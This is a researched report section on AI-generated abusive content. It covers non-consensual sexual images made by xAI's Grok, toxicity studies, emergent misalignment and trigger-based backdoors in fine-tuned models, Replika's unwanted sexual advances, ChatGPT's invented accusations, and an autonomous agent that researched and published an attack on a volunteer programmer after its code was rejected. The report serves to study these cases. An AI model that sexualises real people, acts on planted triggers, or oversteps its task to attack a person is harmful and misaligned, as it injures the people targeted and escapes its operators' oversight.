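Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual sexual images of them. The figure leaves out anyone who does not know such images of them exist.

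Women are the main targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, and concluded that it affects one in six women in the parliament. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on a site. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app beside the politician's biography or portrait. Many of the rest had only leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image. If only live images are counted, the share of women affected is closer to 3%, although a gateway page is abusive even if nobody uses the app.

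Ó Ciardha and colleagues' latest figures on child sexual abuse material are for 2024. That year, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, could act on 380% more reports of AI-generated material than in the year before. The increase reflects how much material people found and reported, as well as how much offenders made. In a separate survey, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children.

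Harassment is not always sexual, and Bengio and colleagues list bullying children with fake images as a separate form. Harassment can also combine sexual humiliation with other kinds. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that xAI's chatbot Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

In impersonation, a person uses AI to imitate someone else's face or voice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes scam advertisements in which AI-generated versions of public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission counts millions of deceptive advertisements, including those made without AI. Scams like these attribute false statements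 to one person in order to defraud another, so they are only partly abusive content in the sense used here.

Blackmail with fabricated images fits this category because the blackmailer uses the image itself as the threat, and can therefore target a child who never sent anyone a picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that fabricated sexual images of the child featured in 11% of the financial sexual extortion reports in which the tactics were identifiable.

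### How synthetic sexual material does harm

A fake image of a real person can do much of the same damage as a genuine one. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both real and synthetic pictures. The interviewees described isolation, a break with their former social life and a feeling that their existence was threatened. Bengio and colleagues point out that some content harms people even when everyone knows a machine made it, which limits what labels and detection software can achieve.

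The harder case is a picture of a child who does not exist. It has no identifiable target, so it sits at the edge of the definition of abusive content used here. Ó Ciardha and colleagues set out seven kinds of harm from AI-generated child abuse material, and several of them do not depend on a real child's likeness:

- Offenders can show a child such pictures to make abuse seem normal, or use them for coercion.
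- Police have to work out whether the child in a realistic picture exists and needs rescuing, which takes time from other cases.
- Custom orders and specialised models create a market that rewards further production.
- Viewers may grow used to the material and move on to worse, or people who would otherwise have held back may start with it because it seems safe.

An AI-generated picture of an invented child can depend in part on the abuse of real children, through the model's training data. Researchers found links to child abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

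Some of these harms are better supported than others. The harms from training data and the extra work for investigators follow from how the technology and policing operate. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say only that escalation "may" happen, and they explain it using general theories of sexual offending. They also reject the opposite theory, that synthetic material gives potential offenders a harmless outlet. The case against the material holds even if the escalation theory is wrong, because the other harms do not depend on it. These arguments do not easily apply to pictures of invented adults, which target no one.

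### Do users cause most toxic output?

Some specialists think users are the main cause of abusive output. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. One expert attributed toxic output to "users prodding the AI", while another pointed to developers' choices. The panel did not vote between these individual comments, but when it rated responsibility, it assigned the most to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both positions can be right, because the person who triggers a harm may not be the one best able to prevent it.

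Studies of chatbot text lend the comment some support. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity came mainly from users, who often wrote toxic messages themselves and frequently encouraged the chatbot to answer in kind. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), only 13 of 52,002 ordinary prompts and responses scored above 0.5 for toxicity, or about one in 4,000. The worst came from requests such as one for an alliterative insult. The scoring software wrongly rated others as toxic, as when someone asked for a word to replace "stupid".

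In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), researchers ran each prompt 100 times because a single run can easily miss a rare response. Most prompts never produced toxic text. But one fragment of a political sentence, which asked for nothing abusive, led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with a LLaMA model and in 3 of 100 with OLMo, another language model. These rates are not typical, because the researchers had picked out the worst prompts. The wording was identical for both models, so the ninefold difference must come from the models.

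A proper test would start with a random sample of complete conversations from several kinds of service, including companion apps. Researchers could then sort the toxic replies into categories. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* calls a toxic reply "demanded" if the user's earlier messages required it, "provoked" if they made it likely, and "hinted" if they suggested it without making it expected. The test would also need a category for toxic replies that nothing in the conversation explains. Researchers could then take the prompts that had not requested abuse and rerun them many times on several models, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

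The result would also depend on what they counted. A novelist who asks for a villain's insults adds to the toxicity score without hurting anyone, whereas one unprovoked message to a frightened user may do a good deal of harm. Users may well cause most toxic output but a smaller share of the harm. Evidence that users caused the output also wouldn't show how much of it a different design would have stopped, which is the main question about the images Grok made for X users.

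### What users asked of Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a reply, and Grok answers in the same public thread. In December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature, and users soon began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. Typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

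*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Nearly all the mentions were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone who had not written the original post. In one thread, a girl who appeared to be a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request. Grok then complied with other users' instructions to put her in revealing clothes, in a Nazi uniform and in an explicit sexual pose, and to mock her with a slur about disability.

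The user chose a victim and wrote a short instruction. Grok then generated a realistic picture, and its account posted it where the woman, her followers and everyone else in the thread could see it. Fontana and colleagues describe this as combining what used to be four steps into one. The target's photograph was often already on X, and generating the new picture also published it.

Later requests show why a list of forbidden words would not have been enough. Fontana and colleagues studied 1,526 conversations from February and March 2026 in which users asked for and obtained intimate images of real people. About 42% involved removing clothes or adding nudity, but users also asked for see-through fabric (15%) or a different pose or camera angle (20%). Some attached a picture of a costume and told Grok to transfer it to the woman in the photograph. A safeguard has to examine the photograph,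 the attachment and the instruction together, because each may look harmless alone.

### Counting the images

The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok began posting far more images on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January.

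Four groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. One of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is a non-profit that Musk had sued over earlier research. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| Source | Period | Material and method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, labelled by a Google model, with 100 checked by hand | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
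| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, labelled by two AI models, with some checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, labelled with the help of AI | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing (including swimwear) or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million |
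| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images, screened by an AI model; one person checked those it flagged | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of conversations |

The first three counts show that sexualised pictures made up a large part of what Grok posted, and probably most of it if swimwear is included. They do not measure how many of the people pictured had refused or would have refused. CCDH's definition of sexualised would include Musk's own bikini picture and a woman's edit of her own photograph.

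CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample and scaled that number up to the 4.6 million images Grok posted in the eleven days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's criteria also covered images of children in swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition everywhere.

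Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and counted conversations, not images, so the fall from 65% to 3% can't be attributed to X's new restrictions. They also tried to account for consent by excluding the 57 of the 1,526 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, which gives a figure of 2.94%.

Most of these later conversations (86%) targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The model classified 23% of the targets as private individuals, but it classified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so the 23% figure could be far from accurate.

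### What X and the regulators did

X initially put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. On 8 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. Lawfare criticised the company for charging for the feature instead of taking it offline until better safeguards were in place. The following week X said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing.

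That worked in part. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images privately on Grok's app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout their five weeks of data, which ended in late March. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, but it does not date the test.

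Several countries banned Grok, and others opened investigations. On 12 January, the communications regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, as Britain's Online Safety Act requires. Ofcom narrowed the case to the duties on illegal content in October, after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding so far. A breach could cost the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

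The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The case was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) described the agreement in May as covering both systems sold for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. The second category could include a general chatbot whose maker never intended it to produce such images. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule before it had enforced the existing ones.

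### The users' part and the design's part

Each picture needed both a user who wanted it and a system that would make it, so removing either would have prevented it. The harm therefore can't sensibly be divided between the two by percentage. It is more useful to ask how much harm each possible change would have prevented.

Fontana and colleagues' data gives an idea of how much abuse banning users could prevent. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 people, about 4% of those who asked Grok for images, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had banned each person after their first confirmed case, 687 of the cases (45%) would not have happened. That is an upper limit, because it assumes instant detection and no new accounts. Even then, the other 839 cases, each with a victim, would still have happened.

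Changes to the system affected all users at once. The volume of images fell when X began to charge, and most bikini pictures of real people stopped when X told Grok's account to refuse them. Since what users wanted presumably hadn't changed, this is fairly strong evidence that X could have prevented many of the images by launching the feature with those limits. The earlier rise in images is harder to attribute to design alone, because Musk's posts also advertised what Grok could do.

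Without Grok, some users would have gone elsewhere. Marsh warns in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI imagery on X goes well beyond Grok, and dedicated nudify apps were easy to find. But the alternatives had never worked on this scale in public. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph would not have looked for a separate tool, uploaded the photograph and published the result themselves.

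It is less clear how far xAI chose this outcome. According to TechSpot, it had offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content since August 2025, so it wanted Grok to produce some. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed and edginess. Part of that argument rests on press reports, including one that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and on allegations in undecided lawsuits.

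Neither the January counts nor the later work by Fontana and colleagues could detect cases in which a user asked for an ordinary edit and received a sexual one. For the January counts, pictures were classified without being matched to their requests. Fontana and colleagues looked only for cases in which the user had explicitly asked for intimate content.

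## Abuse that no one asked for, and what causes it

When a chatbot abuses someone unprompted, the abuse results from decisions people made earlier, though nobody chose the words. Someone selected the training text, wrote the system prompt, picked the examples for further training or decided how a companion app would make money. Some of these people could have foreseen abuse more easily than others. Several causes can also combine in a single reply, as when a system prompt brings out something the model learned in training.

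### Patterns learned from training text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) tested five language models, including GPT-3, on the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages. Each model continued each opening 25 times. Perspective API, a program that estimates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, had rated about 77,000 of the openings as non-toxic. Given a non-toxic opening, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, and the other four models ranged from 44% to 60%. At least 2.7% of GPT-3's individual continuations of non-toxic openings were therefore toxic. All five models also produced toxic text within about 100 attempts when given no opening.

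Some openings led every model to produce toxic text. The harmless-looking ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", which people on the web tend to finish rudely. When Gehman and colleagues trained one of the models, GPT-2, further on non-toxic documents, its chance of a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Training it on toxic documents instead raised the chance to 77%. These changes are good evidence that the training text causes the behaviour. Blocking a list of swearwords only reduced the chance from 48% to 43%.

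Those models lacked the further training that developers now give chatbots, which greatly reduces toxic output. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models, released between about 2022 and 2024, by giving them non-toxic openings. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 20.3% on the paper's measure of toxicity before the further training and 2.6% after it. Mistral 7B's score fell from 21.7% to 4.7%. The test included none of the leading commercial chatbots of late 2026, so these figures do not show how often those chatbots insult people unprompted.

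A model can also lose some of this restraint when developers train it for something else. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary instruction-following models with versions that had learned to reason step by step. Under a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 17.7% for the ordinary models and 41.9% for those trained on written-out reasoning. The test openings were toxic, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to harmless conversations. The increase still matters because nobody was trying to make the models ruder.

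The human decisions here are the developer's choices about what text to train on and how much to test after each later round of training. Since at least 2020, developers have had good reason to expect some abusive replies, although they cannot predict which user will receive one or what it will contain.

### Instructions that set a character or loosen restraint

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and sneered at a Jewish surname. Some of the posts were replies to leading questions, so users had a part in them, but Grok's behaviour changed suddenly and across many threads.

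xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok with instructions, which it said was independent of the language model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours. It told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply above its other values and to repeat the extremist views of users in the same thread.

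That explains the timing, but not why a few lines about tone led Grok to praise Hitler. An instruction can only bring out what a model has learned to produce, and its effect depends on earlier training. In Kini and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt that prohibited toxic language lowered the ordinary models' toxicity from 17.7% to 13.5%, but lowered the toxicity of models trained on written-out reasoning only from 41.9% to 40.9%. Running Grok's July instructions on several models would show how much of the behavior came from the instructions and how much from the model, but only xAI can rerun the version of Grok that was live that day.

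xAI's instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler, and no one is known to have wanted the posts. Yet this is one of the more foreseeable cases. An instruction to copy the tone of other posts, on a network where some people post hatred, will produce hatred in some threads. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay for similar behaviour on the same network nine years earlier. xAI could have tested the new instructions on a sample of hostile threads before using them in public.

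### Narrow training that spreads

Companies often adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found by accident that a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far outside the job, an effect they called "emergent misalignment".

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley and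 colleagues had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model behaved in general.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the hostility. The effect was also weaker when the training requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for teaching, which meant the answers still had flaws but no longer looked malicious.

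Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it after training. This almost eliminated the broad hostility, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Their explanation is that the line already accounts for the bad answers, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

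#### How widespread the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code. They avoided test prompts that invited a hostile answer. One prompt was the start of a sentence about what the speaker would do after someone betrayed their trust. The version of one model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg before shooting them.

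Only two of the 12 models became more hostile in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse behaviour after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. This does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the four were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

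Smaller models are vulnerable to other kinds of training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. The form of the examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the effect shrank by about half on average.

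#### How much of it is abuse

None of these rates measures abusive content as such. An answer that praises slavery or recommends a fraud counts as misaligned even if it attacks no one. Domingues and colleagues measured abusive and toxic content separately, as one of eight behaviours, in eight open models that they fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They expressed the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of abusive replies before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every reply became abusive. If a model's replies were abusive 10% of the time before and 55% afterwards, Δ would be 0.5.

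Averaged over the datasets, Δ for abusive content was 0.64 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 in Llama-3.3-70B, and between 0.05 and 0.19 in five other models. It was zero in Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also became less capable, which may explain part of its score.

The test prompts were designed to draw out each behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often a fine-tuned model abuses people unprompted. They still show an effect of the training data, because models fine-tuned on the same requests with good answers hardly changed on the same tests.

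#### Why it spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad examples strengthen a persona the model can already adopt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler components, and found one component that they labelled the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions.

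If this is right, the character must come from the original training text. Vetter and colleagues looked for its source by searching a million web documents for passages that activated similar components in open models. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it hostile, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same content did. The character may come from the stories, but whether a chatbot adopts it seems to depend on the format of the examples.

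Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts. The more similar the prompt, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Telling a model to act evil produced no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching characters. Domingues and colleagues say the cause remains contested.

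The repair is also less certain than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again.

#### What a company could have expected

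This kind of hostility stems from a decision to fine-tune on flawed examples, which a company might make simply because it has not checked its data. In 2024 a company could hardly have predicted that bad code would produce threats, but now it could. Li and colleagues' method indicates before training which prompts are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found that hostility usually appeared late in training, so stopping earlier avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. All of this evidence comes from deliberate experiments, so it doesn't show how often ordinary commercial fine-tuning has led to the abuse of a real person.

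### Companion chatbots that make sexual advances

The best evidence on unwanted sexual advances is *AI-induced sexual harassment*, a study of Replika's app-store reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. The researchers removed very short and very long reviews, then kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. People read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews.

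The study probably missed some complaints. It left out the longest and probably most detailed reviews to save money, and people checked only a small sample of the reviews that GPT-3.5 did not flag. A review could fall into more than one of the categories below.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
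| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety features that failed, such as downvoting, commands to stop or a non-romantic setting | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

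Some users who had chosen a brother or friend role for Replika still received advances. Another 21 reviewers said they were minors. One reviewer said the chatbot kept sexualising them in roleplay after they told it their age.

The timing of the complaints suggests that the company's decisions contributed. Complaints rose after Replika's characters became able to send selfies in September 2022. At first, only female characters sent erotic ones. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of the month's reviews in December, when male characters began sending erotic selfies too. (The study gives the peak as December 2023, but its data ends before then and its timeline points to 2022.) Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. Press coverage cannot easily explain the peak, because most of it came later. Complaints had also risen after the company moved from GPT-3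 to its own model, which it had fine-tuned on user feedback. This kind of fine-tuning shifts a model toward the tastes of the users who give the most feedback, and the study cites evidence that most Replika users were young men.

The label "unrequested" is hard to apply to the 93 reviews about subscriptions. Some users received a blurred sexual image and then an invitation to pay to see it. If the company scripted that sequence, the advances count as directed abuse because a person ordered them, even though the user never wanted them. If the model had learned that flirting kept people talking, no one ordered them. The reviews don't show which happened, but the company's code and training records could.

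In either case, Replika's maker had ample warning, since complaints of harassment had appeared from the app's release in 2017, five years before it added erotic selfies. The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger than the evidence that the company trained the chatbot to maximise the time people spent with it, because reviewers could see the offers of paid content but not what the training rewarded.

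### Invented accusations

An AI system can also defame someone without using hostile language. In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. No one had accused him of such a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Other people have sued for defamation over similar false claims.

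A model writes a false accusation the same way it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. When the question is about a little-known person, it has few facts to draw on. Articles about otherwise unknown people often concern crimes, so the model may well invent one. This can happen even if the model has learned no hostility, and a toxicity filter is unlikely to catch the accusation because it is worded as neutrally as a news report.

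A user's question can make a false accusation more likely without asking for one. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT said that Jonathan Turley, another law professor, had harassed a student on a trip to Alaska. It cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, and the trip had never taken place. Volokh had asked for real cases, so the false claim about Turley was unrequested even though Volokh had raised the subject of harassment.

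Users who believe a chatbot's false claims can also spread them. Replika told some users that it was watching them through their cameras. *AI-induced sexual harassment* attributes this to the chatbot making things up, but one reviewer believed the claim and publicly accused Replika workers in India of spying on users.

Before such accusations occur, developers have decided to release a model that makes things up and to let it answer questions about private individuals without checking a source. They can foresee that some answers will accuse innocent people, but not which people. They could reduce the risk by having the model make claims about crimes only when it has found a reliable source.

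### Why "no one asked for it" is hard to establish

Zhang and colleagues studied cropped screenshots, but even a complete conversation may not show everything that influenced a reply. Many assistants now carry notes from one conversation to the next. If a user asked for harsh mockery weeks ago and the assistant saved that preference, a cruel reply today will look unprovoked in the transcript.

Roleplay creates a different difficulty, because a user can agree to a scene without agreeing to everything that happens in it. Some people who had paid for Replika's "romantic partner" setting complained that it assaulted them in roleplay. Their purchase is evidence that they wanted intimacy, but not that they wanted the assault.

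Hidden instructions can lead to an abusive reply without mentioning abuse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' "evil assistant" line. The models showed little hostility under standard tests, but some hostility returned when a system prompt told them that they wrote insecure code. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. An investigator could therefore miss the cause by reading only the system prompt, which does not ask for hostility, or by testing the model without that prompt, when it shows little hostility.

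A person can also arrange for abuse in advance by planting a trigger in the training data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure examples that contained a specific string of characters and 6,000 secure ones that did not. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the string appeared. If someone planted such a trigger in a public model, a user could set it off by pasting in a document that contains the string. The conversation would include no request for abuse, even though someone had arranged for it.

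### The evidence an investigator would need

Most of the records that could show why a system wrote something are in the hands of the operator and the developer.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The complete conversation from the company's servers, including edited and deleted messages | Whether the user asked for the abuse, provoked it or withdrew an earlier request |
| Saved memories, roleplay settings and purchases | Whether an earlier session or a chosen character steered the reply |
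| The system prompt and any persona file in force at that moment, with their change history | Whether the operator ordered the behaviour or made it more likely |
| Web pages, posts and documents that the system had read | Whether an outsider had hidden instructions in them, or the system had copied their tone |
| The exact model version, its settings and the filter logs | Whether others can reproduce the reply, and whether a safeguard failed |
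| Training data, test results and earlier complaints | Whether someone had planted a trigger, and what the developer knew |

With these records, an investigator could recreate the original situation, run it many times, and then remove one element at a time. If removing a saved memory stops the abuse, that memory contributed to it. If the abuse continues with a neutral system prompt and no memories, the model itself is the more likely cause. Running the same conversation on the model as it was before fine-tuning would show whether the fine-tuning mattered. All of these tests are possible only if the company kept the old version of the model.

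Reruns are much better at confirming a cause than at ruling one out. If a reply does not recur in n runs, the investigator can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without the reply, the rate could still be almost one in 1,000. An abusive reply that a model gives once in a million times would almost certainly not reappear in that many runs, so failing to reproduce it is no evidence that the user faked or provoked it.

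## The software agent that published an attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. This is the best-documented case of an AI agent attacking a stranger. The agent blogged about its work and left a public trail on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Its operator later described the set-up but quoted only a few of the messages they had sent to the agent. The most important missing records are the other messages, which could show whether anyone asked for the attack.

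### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. His four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the fullest account of the case. He explains that poor AI-written code had been flooding projects like his. Matplotlib's maintainers therefore required a human contributor who could show that they understood the change they were submitting.

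On 10 February the agent submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. By the agent's measurements, this cut the time for the operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and set it aside as practice for new programmers. Writing up and testing the task had taken him longer than making the change would have. He closed the request, saying the task was for human contributors. The maintainers later concluded that the gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

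### The article and the apology

The agent published the roughly 1,100-word article "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" about 30 to 40 minutes after the rejection, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a timeline that predates the operator's statement. The agent called the rejection discrimination and wrote that Shambaugh had acted from "insecurity, plain and simple" and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this", and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. The article belittles a named person, so it is abusive content by this report's definition, whether or not a court would find it defamatory.

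In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described how it had produced the article. Under the note "Research the target", it listed the commands it had used to retrieve Shambaugh's GitHub profile and past contributions. It found at least seven accepted speed improvements by Shambaugh and accused him of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed-up but not the agent's 36% one. It then wrote the article, uploaded it to its blog and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. *Two Hours of War* also includes the heading "Counterattack" and the lesson "Research is weaponizable". The article and the comment were public, but reading a profile leaves no public trace, so the list of commands depends on the agent's own account.

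The agent then apologised in the discussion under the pull request and on its blog. Longterm Wiki dates the apology to 11 February, the same day as the attack, and quotes the agent's admission that its response had been "inappropriate and personal". The article stayed online, and the agent kept working. On 12 February it was monitoring its pull requests in seven other projects and planned to keep checking them every 30 minutes, according to *Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026). A maintainer of one of those projects, the chemistry package PySCF, had already suggested blocking it.

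The attack persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication.

### The operator and the set-up

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They apologised to Shambaugh, but only "if" the experiment had personally harmed him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

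The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer using almost any language model. OpenClaw stores its data on the user's computer, with no central server between the user and the agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). No company could therefore switch the agent off centrally or supply a complete log of what it had done. The operator also rotated between models from several providers so that no single provider would see everything. To protect their own data, the operator kept the agent in an isolated virtual machine and gave it separate accounts.

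The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own tasks for finding projects, checking for mentions of its name and responding to issues, and to blog often so that the operator could follow its work without receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described their own part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

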